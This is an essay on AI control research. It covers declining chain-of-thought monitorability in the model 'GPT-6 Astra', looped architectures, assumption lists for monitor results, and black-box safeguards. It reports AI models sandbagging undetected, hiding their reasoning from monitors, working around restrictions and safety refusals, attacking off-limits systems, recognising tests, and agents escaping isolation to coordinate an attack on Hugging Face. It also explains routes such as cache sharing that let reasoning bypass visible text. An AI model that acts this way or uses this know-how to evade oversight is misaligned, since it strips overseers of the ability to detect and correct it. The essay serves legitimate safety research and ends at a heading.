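OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers planted a hint and asked Sol whether it had changed Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. Sol saw either only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or the full record.

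OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor caught, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it cleared. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every real case but score zero.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it saw only the chain of thought and when it saw the full record. With only the chain of thought, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. When the monitor saw only actions, it did better on Astra. Some of that improvement is real, because in two tests Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But some of it came from the monitor's mistakes in judging Sol, and in one test Astra hid a violation less well than Sol did. Monitors that could read the chain of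 thought still did much better overall than monitors limited to actions.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At the medium reasoning setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared once OpenAI compared long chains of the same length. The difference remained in a test of destructive actions and in another on health questions, where Astra's reasoning gave a plausible explanation that left out what had influenced the answer.

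The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without reasoning in text, including some that required an immediate numerical answer.

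OpenAI also tested whether the models could control their chains of thought when told to. A low score is better for oversight, since a model that can't change how it writes its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. The test pairs exam-style questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. On UK AISI's version of the test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%.

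#### Tests in which OpenAI asked the model to avoid detection

In another group of tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and, in most cases, to hide it from the monitor. When monitors had access only to the chain of thought, Astra evaded them much more often than Sol did. In a sabotage test set in a copy of OpenAI's own systems, a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught nearly everything. OpenAI's day-to-day monitoring sometimes failed to give a case the top priority needed to alert the security team.

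The worst results were for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra still had to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI gave it a coding task along with a secret mathematics problem, chosen to require between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve these problems, but a monitor with access to the full record always noticed when it did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, suggests based on such results that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

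That may be too optimistic. OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't know what to look for. A harmful task can also involve a lot of innocent-looking reasoning, which a model could write down without revealing its purpose. The result does show that property 1 (hard problems require written reasoning) still holds for Astra when a problem is long enough.

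### Results that improved

OpenAI reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in most alignment tests and was better at resisting prompt injection, which is an attempt to redirect an agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. The table shows some results from the system card. Lower is better in every row.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on off-limits infrastructure during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
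| Attempts to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Unintended harmful outcomes in simulated office work, without extra instructions on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Runs in which the agent followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
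| Successful prompt injections within 15 attempts, in tests by the company Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Most of these tests are based on what the model did, so a shorter chain of thought doesn't affect them. It could affect the coding figure, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there from the chain of thought. OpenAI re-ran the last step of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and the number of serious flags fell from 73 to 34. If Astra wrote less about what it was doing, part of the fall could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

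Astra also seems to recognise tests more often than Sol. In the simulated coding work, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at one reasoning setting. Given this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

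UK AISI's results were less favourable than most of OpenAI's. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour.

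OpenAI says it was confident enough to release Astra, despite the fall in monitorability, because the model was better aligned. That may be a reasonable decision for a company weighing all the risks together. But the reasoning doesn't work as a control argument, because control measures are supposed to prevent serious harm even if the alignment results are wrong.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI says Astra has less need to write because it is more capable. In the system card, it says it is quite confident that the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought is "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It is also fairly confident that significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought did not cause the rise. The rise coincided with the growing ability to work without written reasoning.

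In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives a further reason. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning they want to leave alone from the output they want to train.

Raschka also doubts that loops are to blame. He accepts that a model with more loops might write fewer intermediate steps, but says the same would happen if a developer made the model bigger, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol.

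The case for architecture rests mostly on the size of the jump. Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought was more than eight times Sol's. A doubling of depth could, in principle, explain much of that. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of this time horizon. If that relationship held for Astra, a network twice as deep would have a time horizon longer by a factor of

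$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

and the full jump would take about 2.3 times the depth.

This calculation is rough. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is. Running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. The post's author isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure either, because the experiments had several confounding factors. Still, the calculation suggests that "within a factor of two" leaves room for a large effect.

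OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had not seen this in earlier models. Astra's greater depth might have made the increase possible, but it can't fully explain it, because a network's design normally stays the same during that stage.

The system card's denial is also fairly narrow. It covers control over the chain of thought, while loops should most directly affect what a model can do without one. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, has made the broader claim that monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of architecture. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would show this, such as a comparison between Astra and a similar model without loops. A controlled study of other looped models exists, but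 only OpenAI could do one on Astra.

For now, greater capability is the better-supported explanation, largely because OpenAI has been able to investigate and its critics have not. It is also more worrying for control research, because leading developers can choose not to use loops but are unlikely to stop making their models more capable. OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause and whether it can reverse the change in future models.

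### Looping compared with an ordinary network of equal depth

Raschka's point about bigger models follows from the equal-depth argument that monitoring depends on total depth, not on whether the layers repeat. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees, and speculates that a looped network might be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because reusing weights limits what it can compute.

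The reply is that loops make it much cheaper to add depth later. A deeper ordinary network is slower and more expensive to train, and its depth is then fixed. A developer could train a looped model mostly with a few loops and later run it with many, perhaps after a little extra training. The same author therefore thinks someone is much more likely to build a looped model that takes 10,000 steps in a row than an ordinary one that does. By comparison, GPT-3 took about 400 steps for each token.

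This reply is strong only if running many loops is worth the computing power it uses. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a far larger saving than *SMELT* estimated for training. In practice, larger models have tended to use fewer loops. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, while Loopie, a July 2026 model with 20 billion, uses two. These figures come from a literature summary that the post's author, who had not read most of the papers, asked an AI model to write, but they fit the looped models that companies announced in November, which run their layers two or three times.

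Nobody has established how much depth would be too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never takes more than 100,000 steps without passing through readable words. GPT-3 could run about 250 loops under that rule. Geoffrey Irving, who has been consulting specialists in circuit complexity, objects that a limit on depth has to be very low to guarantee much. He calls a limit in the hundreds of layers a "fake bound".

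The post also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests. If so, doubling the number of layers would help a model much less with evading monitors than with mathematics.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the equal-depth argument is a good response to the claim that loops make Astra unusually opaque. It doesn't address Greenblatt's question of how easily OpenAI could increase the depth. OpenAI hasn't said how many loops Astra can use or how many it used in training.

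### Gemini 4 Argon and the Mythos-class models

Other developers have reported similar problems in milder terms. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of its newest leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging compared to past models", but says the chain of thought is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has also raised concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

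If none of these models use loops, the decline at three companies would support OpenAI's view that greater capability is the main cause. But outsiders can't check this without details of the architectures. They also can't easily compare the size of the declines, because each company relies largely on its own private tests and there is no standard method. Google DeepMind's milder wording could mean that Argon is easier to monitor than Astra, or only that the company tested different things.

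### What a gradual loss means for hedging

A change of architecture can undermine a safety argument even when the new model still writes out its reasoning. Astra is still a language model that writes a chain of thought, and developers can run most of the same control measures on it as on Sol, the same company's previous flagship. But a safety argument that relied on reading Sol's chain of thought to catch sandbagging would have been badly wrong about Astra.

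A plan that starts only when developers abandon language models would therefore start too late. Researchers would need to repeat the important measurements on each new model, whether or not anyone reports a new design. Those measurements would have detected Astra's decline whichever explanation is correct. Someone watching only for new architectures would have depended on a press report and, if OpenAI is right about the cause, would have been watching for something that didn't cause the decline.

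The decline was also uneven. Monitors that saw Astra's actions still caught most of the sabotage, so measures that don't need the chain of thought help protect against destructive acts. They protect much less against sandbagging, where the action is just a wrong answer and a monitor can't easily tell whether the model gave it on purpose.

A gradual decline in monitorability also makes it harder to decide when to stop. No single step may look serious enough to justify holding back a model, especially one that scores better on alignment. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, was heavily criticized for it and released the model anyway, which suggests that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

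## Writing down what each result needs from the system

Suppose a company builds a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions of its coding agent. In tests, the monitor catches 90% of harmful acts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A year later the company switches to a new agent and needs to know whether the 90% figure still applies. If the researchers recorded only the figure, the company has to repeat the whole test to find out. If they also recorded what the figure depended on, the company can check those points first.

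A useful record has four entries for each property of the system that the result needs:

- the property itself
- the evidence that the current system has it
- what would show that the property has failed
- what remains of the result in that case

### Where the method comes from

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when it had become risky to plan for a single expected future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that a plausible event could overturn within the period they are planning for. For each of these, they define signposts, events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening. They then define shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions,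 which prepare for its failure. For the company with the monitor, a signpost could be that agents solve a growing number of hard problems without written reasoning. Refusing to buy agents that reason in vectors would be a shaping action, and building a second monitor that needs only the agents' actions would be a hedging action.

Most assumptions don't deserve this much attention. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* concentrates on those that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them.

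Safety engineers keep similar records. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate one of its claims. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in the current wind unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The paper reviews 46 others and concludes that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often poorly. It proposes a card that records the assumptions behind a defeater, the version of the system it applies to, the events that should prompt engineers to reassess it, and the risk that remains after any fix. The paper demonstrates the card in only two case studies.

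Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a case much like the monitor's. An invented robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The draft safety case has a table of 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. One open, high-severity defeater is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked. The safety case covers three months. If the company moves to a new version of the model, the agent can't merge code again until the company revalidates the system.

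Writing down a result's scope also guards against claiming too much. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 with the headline claim that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument covered only harm through scheming, in one internal setting.

Software verification has a stricter version of the same idea. In an assume-guarantee contract, an engineer states an assumption $A$ about a component's surroundings and a guarantee $G$ that the component meets whenever $A$ is true:

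$$A \Rightarrow G$$

If the engineer later replaces something in the surroundings, the proof for the component still stands, and only $A$ needs checking again. The monitor's result has the same form. If the agent has certain properties, the monitor catches 90% of harmful acts. But the researchers measured the 90% on a sample rather than proved it, so the list can't give the certainty of a real contract. The list has a fourth entry because a contract guarantees nothing once $A$ is false, and a company with an agent already at work needs to know how much protection it has left.

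### The list for the monitor

The company tested its monitor on 200 harmful acts and 10,000 harmless ones. The monitor flagged 180 of the harmful acts and 100 of the harmless ones. The researchers then hid the agent's reasoning and ran the test again. This time the monitor caught 120 of the 200 harmful acts, or 60%, with the same number of false alarms. The extra run cost little, and it told them what would be left if the reasoning became useless. (All of these figures are invented.)

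The monitor is a trusted model that repeats doubtful steps from a saved state before raising an alarm, so the full result depends on all six properties.

| Property | Evidence that it holds | Sign that it has failed | What remains of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard problems require written reasoning | The agent fails hard tasks when it can't write | It starts to solve them | 60%, from actions alone |
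| 2. Deployed weights are the tested weights | The two files are identical | The files differ | The test, which the company can run again |
| 3. Agents exchange readable text | The log contains every message between agents | Agents coordinate without any logged messages | The measured rates, but only for agents working alone |
| 4. Developer can log and block actions | Attempts to act outside the interface fail | Something changes and no logged action explains it | Nothing reliable, since the monitor may not see what the agent does |
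| 5. Trusted model understands the work | It finds flaws that researchers planted | It misses more of them | Fixed rules that block certain actions, and checks by people |
| 6. Researchers can repeat a run | Restored runs behave like the originals | They start to diverge | 90%, but with more false alarms |

Some of the tests this needs already exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive automatic score for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The score measures how a model reasons by default and does not account for strategic behaviour. A high score would therefore not be enough to rely on, though a low one would be a clear warning.

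Suppose the new agent has recurrent depth, meaning that it loops its layers, and can carry out half of the 200 harmful acts without writing down a plan. If those acts are no harder than the rest to spot from actions alone, the monitor catches 60% of them and 90% of the others, or 75% overall. But control research assumes that the agent may be trying to cause harm, and such an agent could favour acts that need no written plan. The company should therefore count on catching no more than 60% until it has repeated the test.

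**After continual learning.** If the agent's weights change every night, the 90% and the 60% apply to an agent that no longer exists. The company can still rerun its test cases at regular intervals. It also needs to track the false alarm rate. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, a 1% rate means about 1,000 false alarms a day, which a large team might manage to review. If the agent picked up new habits that the monitor flagged and the rate rose to 3%, there would be about 3,000. The team would have to ignore most of them, even if the monitor caught as many harmful acts as before.

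The company tested agents that worked alone. If it switched to agents with shared internal states, several of them could divide up a task without leaving any messages to read, and one agent's actions might mean little without the others'. This would make the 60% out of date too, because the fallback also depends on property 3. The company could still log and block actions, but it would have to combine the agents' logs and measure the monitor's performance on whole groups.

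### How likely the full result is to last

Suppose each of the six properties has a 90% chance of lasting for the next three years. If they fail independently, the chance that all six last is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If the six properties can only fail together, the chance is 90%. The same estimates therefore support very different conclusions, and it is a mistake to multiply them without asking what could make the properties fail.

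In reality, some changes would affect one property and others would affect many. Latent reasoning mainly takes away property 1, while world models trained by trial and error would remove or weaken all six. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that ends all six, plus separate risks to each property that bring its overall chance of lasting back to 90%. The chance that all six last is then

$$0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.95}\right)^6 \approx 0.69$$

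That looks better than 53%, but the chance of losing all six properties at once is much higher. It is at least 5% with the shared event, compared with one in a million if the failures are independent.

The monitor needs every property, so losing any one means losing the full result. Whether failures are independent matters more for a company that has a backup. If two measures each have a 90% chance of lasting, the chance of losing both is 1% if they fail independently and 10% if they fail together. Barrett and colleagues claimed in their own case that four properties of the system were jointly sufficient for safety, which requires that the four have no failure mode in common. They list a possible shared failure mode as an open defeater of high severity.

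Some engineers count resolved defeaters instead of using probabilities, writing 4|6 when they have resolved four out of six. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count also wouldn't show whether a single event could undo all four resolutions.

Nobody has good estimates of how long the six properties will last, so these calculations are mainly useful for comparing designs. Other things being equal, a measure that needs fewer properties is more likely to last. The action-only version of the monitor doesn't need property 1, which raises its chance of lasting from 53% to 59% if failures are independent. That gain is too small to justify losing a third of the detections, so it makes more sense to use the full monitor while it works and keep the action-only version as a fallback.

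### How a stated premise exposed an exception

Property 1 relies on Korbak and colleagues' premise that what a later layer has computed can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it into the chain of thought. A layer can directly use what the layer before it computed for any token so far, but not what a later layer computed for any of those tokens. In a model with $L$ layers, a chain of computation can therefore have at most $L$ steps before it has to pass through text, however many tokens the model has processed.

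The authors explicitly limit the claim to Transformers and name new architectures as a threat to it.

In September 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong described a kind of looped model for which the premise is false. Models keep their vectors for earlier tokens in a cache, and a looped model may need a separate set for every loop, which takes a lot of memory. Huginn, the research model from 2025, has an option to save memory by reusing a fixed number of cache slots.

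Suppose a model has ten loops and five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The next token's first loop then reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. Information has moved from a later stage of the computation to an earlier one without passing through text.

If the slots weren't shared, the longest chain without text would be ten loops. With sharing, each further token can add about five, so after $n$ tokens the longest chain is roughly

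$$10 + 5(n-1) \text{ loops}$$

After 100 tokens, that is about 505 loops. The model still has to produce tokens to reach this depth, but they could be meaningless filler, because the cache carries the intermediate results. A limit on the number of loops per token therefore doesn't limit how long the model can reason without showing it in its tokens. Such a limit also isn't enough for the theorem by He and colleagues to cover a looped model, because the theorem requires a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the problem.

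The post shows that such a path can exist, but not that any trained model has learned to do useful reasoning along it. Its author also gave several models long calculations to do without written reasoning, but the results can't show whether Astra, which did best, shares its cache.

The critic could find the exception by comparing one sentence in the position paper with one design, without access to any company's model. If Korbak and colleagues had said only that chains of thought were informative in their tests, a critic would have had to wait for a model whose chains of thought were uninformative. The exception also shows how to repair the premise, since Property 1 requires a limit on the longest chain of computation across the whole output rather than a separate limit for each token. The company with the monitor could add this requirement to its list and ask its supplier whether the agent's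 cache lets later loops feed into earlier ones.

Otherwise, the company would probably not notice such a change. Someone could turn on cache sharing to save memory and leave the weights unchanged, so the check on property 2 would still pass.

Some chain-of-thought monitoring works without this premise. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and a monitor can catch some misbehaviour as long as they keep doing so. But Korbak and colleagues consider relying on this propensity generally less robust, since future models might have reasons to stop.

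### A roadmap for chain-of-thought safety cases

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) applies this approach to a whole class of control measures. It proposes a safety case with two claims. The first is that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. The second is that a monitor reading the chain of thought will detect any ability to cause one that written reasoning gives the model. The chain of thought only has to reveal the dangerous reasoning that the model can't do without it, which is a much weaker requirement than reflecting everything the model computes.

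Schulz then works backwards to what would have to be true and draws the requirements as a tree. The most basic one is that leading systems are still reasoning models. They have to read and write language, do more computing than a single pass through the network allows, and leave some product of that computing that people can read, directly or after translation. Schulz says his entire research agenda depends on this. If another paradigm takes over before AI becomes dangerously capable, he expects the methods to become irrelevant.

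To support the first claim, developers would test for dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in text. These tests can go wrong in two ways:

- They can overestimate the model, because it may work through the problem in its answer when it can't use the chain of thought.
- They can underestimate the model, because it may underperform on purpose, or because the testers didn't let it produce filler tokens, which can give a model extra room to compute.

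Underestimating is the dangerous mistake because it would lead developers to trust a monitor that the model doesn't need to get past. Schulz therefore suggests providing filler tokens during the test and even training a copy of the model to use them.

Schulz set up public prediction markets to look for signs of failure. People bet on whether leading models will have stopped being reasoning models, or started reasoning in vectors, by various dates up to 2030. A model counts as reasoning in vectors if an internal state can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a token. A model limited to three loops per token would not count, but one with a shared cache probably would. Someone who looked only at the number of loops could misjudge the second model.

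The roadmap is weakest on what would remain if models stopped writing readable reasoning. Schulz would then try to translate their internal states into text, using either the same model or a separate one. He cites an experimental design that can switch between vectors and words, but he says researchers still have to work out how to train a translator and check that its translations are faithful. His fallback is still a research project, whereas the company with the monitor had at least measured its 60%.

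The first claim may also become false long before the system stops meeting the basic requirement. Astra is still a reasoning model, but it did far better without a chain of thought than its predecessor did.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

The obvious objection is that a list includes only the assumptions its writers thought of and may miss the one that fails. Dewar accepts that planners can't identify every way a plan could go wrong. Research on monitorability gives the objection some support, since the list of things that might reduce monitorability keeps growing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) names four that other researchers had raised, including latent reasoning and training that penalises what a monitor finds, and adds training with a badly specified reward as a fifth. Schulz's list of what might make models encode their reasoning ends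 with an entry for pressures that nobody has considered yet.

The monitor's list is less exposed to this problem because it contains properties of the system rather than the causes of their failure. If the chain of thought became less informative for any reason, the company would see the gap between the 90% with reasoning and the 60% without it shrink when it repeated the two tests. Similarly, a test with filler tokens could reveal the effect of a shared cache even if the testers didn't know such caches existed.

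A written list also lets other people find what its authors missed. Dewar suggests presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages readers to add any obvious one that is missing. RAND applied the method to a draft of future Army doctrine and agreed on 23 assumptions with the officers who had written it. Eight were implicit, such as the assumption that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 as examples and say that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving safety cases, makes the search for defeaters a regular part of the work, to counter people's tendency to look for evidence that supports their own arguments.

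But a company can identify an assumption and still not prepare for its failure. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Listing assumptions can also become a formality. Barrett and colleagues warn that safety documents written with AI can look coherent even when no one understands the system they describe.

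There isn't much evidence that the method prevents failures. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. For control research, the better argument is that making a list takes very little work compared with running the experiments it describes, provided the list stays short enough for someone to check whenever a new model comes out. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit but say that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many.

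## Preferring measures that do not look inside the model

Measures that don't look inside the model tend to make the fewest assumptions. Suppose a developer replaces a coding agent with one that reasons in internal vectors. The new agent still has to receive a task and change files to be useful, so a rule that keeps it out of the payroll database works as before. But a tool that searched the old network's layers for signs of deception may not work at all.

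A black-box measure uses only a system's inputs, outputs and actions, while a white-box measure reads or changes the system's internal states. One reason to prefer black-box measures as a hedge is that every AI system, whatever its architecture, has to take in information and affect the world, and developers can watch and restrict both. But somebody also has to understand what they are watching, and the system has to behave in tests much as it will later, which having inputs and outputs doesn't guarantee.

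### What each kind of measure assumes

The table orders five classes of measure by how much they assume about a system's design, starting with the least.

| Measure | What it needs | Properties it relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and isolation | The system can affect the world only through channels that the developer controls | 4 | Harm that the permissions allow, and routes that nobody knew about |
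| Action logs | The log is complete, and a checker can tell harmful actions from harmless ones | 4 and 5, plus 3 for groups of agents | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Behavioural tests | Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | 2 | A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Reading the chain of thought | The system writes out its reasoning in language that the checker understands | 1 and 5 | Reasoning that the system never wrote down |
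| Reading internal states | The developer has access to the network and a tool that fits it | 2 | Anything the tool doesn't look for |

Permissions come first because they can stop a system from opening a file however it reasons. They work only if the system can't find a way around them, which depends on its abilities, and a more capable system of the same design could find one.

Behavioural tests run on almost any system that can attempt a task. But if the system keeps learning after it is tested, the results may no longer describe the system in use, even though the tests still run.

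Reading internal states comes last because someone has to build or adapt a tool for each network. But unlike reading the chain of thought, it doesn't require the model to write anything. For example, the best monitor Ferreira and colleagues tested also worked for latent reasoning. A developer that lost the chain of thought might therefore need white-box measures more than before.

### Why chain-of-thought monitoring depends on architecture

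Chain-of-thought monitoring may not outlast the Transformer, even though a monitor can read the chain of thought like any other text output, without access to the weights or knowledge of how the network produced it.

A system has to act to cause harm, but it doesn't always have to write down its reasoning. If an agent deletes a company's backups, a complete log records the deletion whatever kind of network chose it. The log includes the plan only if the network needed to write it out or happened to. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chain-of-thought monitoring requires that the monitor can read the incriminating part of the reasoning whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that needs reasoning. Whether the model has to write that part out depends largely on its architecture.

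In a test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. When they added that a monitor could read its reasoning but not its actions, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks, although the instructions didn't ask it to hide anything. The monitor that read only the reasoning caught substantially fewer attacks than it did when Astra hadn't been told about it, while a monitor with the full record caught all of them.

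Davies and Bearman list five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. The model has to need written reasoning for complex problems, write it in readable language, and write what it actually computed. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only actions. A move to latent reasoning would break the first condition and make the other four irrelevant.

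Training can break some of the other conditions without any change to the architecture. UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases. A model could also write fluent English that carries a second meaning. To test for this, researchers reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

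### What monitors lose without the reasoning

In OpenAI's tests of ordinary behaviour, monitors did better with Astra's reasoning than with its actions alone. OpenAI notes that *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, found the same pattern and also found that monitoring generally improved as models wrote longer chains of thought.

Reading a model's reasoning can help a lot when the harm is hard to see. Nathan Helm-Burger reports on the forum LessWrong that monitors that also read the reasoning caught two to seven times as much subtle code sabotage as monitors that saw only actions. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of sabotage. A small flaw in a program looks the same whether it is accidental or deliberate, so the reasoning may be the only evidence of intent.

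When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the comparison between single sources was reversed, and monitors that could see the actions did much better than monitors that saw only the reasoning. These results are more relevant to control research than the tests of ordinary behaviour, because control research has to plan for a model that is trying to hide something. Seeing the reasoning can still help, as it did in Helm-Burger's figures, where the models were also trying to evade detection. But Astra controls what it writes much better than earlier models did, so the advantage of seeing the reasoning may be smaller for models like it.

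Reading the reasoning can also expose sandbagging, as long as the model can't hide it there. On the questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that looked for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when Sol was told to hide them, but few of Astra's when Astra was told the same. The actions alone help little, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Even with the full record, a monitor has to be good at spotting sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system saw the full record but caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on the same questions, even when the models weren't told to hide them. On a set of programming tasks, that layer caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when Astra wasn't trying to hide it and 2.1% when it was.

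Monitoring actions can also depend on architecture. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found that action-only monitoring was much weaker than reading the reasoning. On some tasks, action-only monitoring became even weaker as the number of loops rose, in several examples because the final answers became shorter and left out explanations. The "actions" in such tests include what a model tells the user. A record of file changes should be less sensitive to the number of loops than a record of explanations.

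Developers can track this by measuring detection with and without the reasoning, but they need to report both rates, not just the gap. The company in the earlier example caught 90% of harmful acts with the reasoning and 60% without it. If the gap shrank to five points, the rates could be 65% and 60%, which would mean that the reasoning no longer helped much. They could also be 90% and 85%, which would mean that monitoring of actions had improved. Only the first change would be bad news, but Davies and Bearman suggest that in either case developers should reconsider how much priority to give the chain of thought.

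### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several black-box measures failed at OpenAI, and the agents' written reasoning helped investigators find out what had happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents worked in separate, isolated environments and were not supposed to contact each other or reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

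The agents got out through flaws in a service that their environments shared. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The published accounts do not attribute the escape to a new architecture. Isolation, the measure that assumes least about a system's design, failed because the agents were more capable and persistent than the people who set it up had planned for.

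OpenAI also had records of what the agents were doing, but nobody connected them in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

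Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert about unusual account activity on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Monitoring of actions did work, but only after the harm was done.

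#### What the reasoning added

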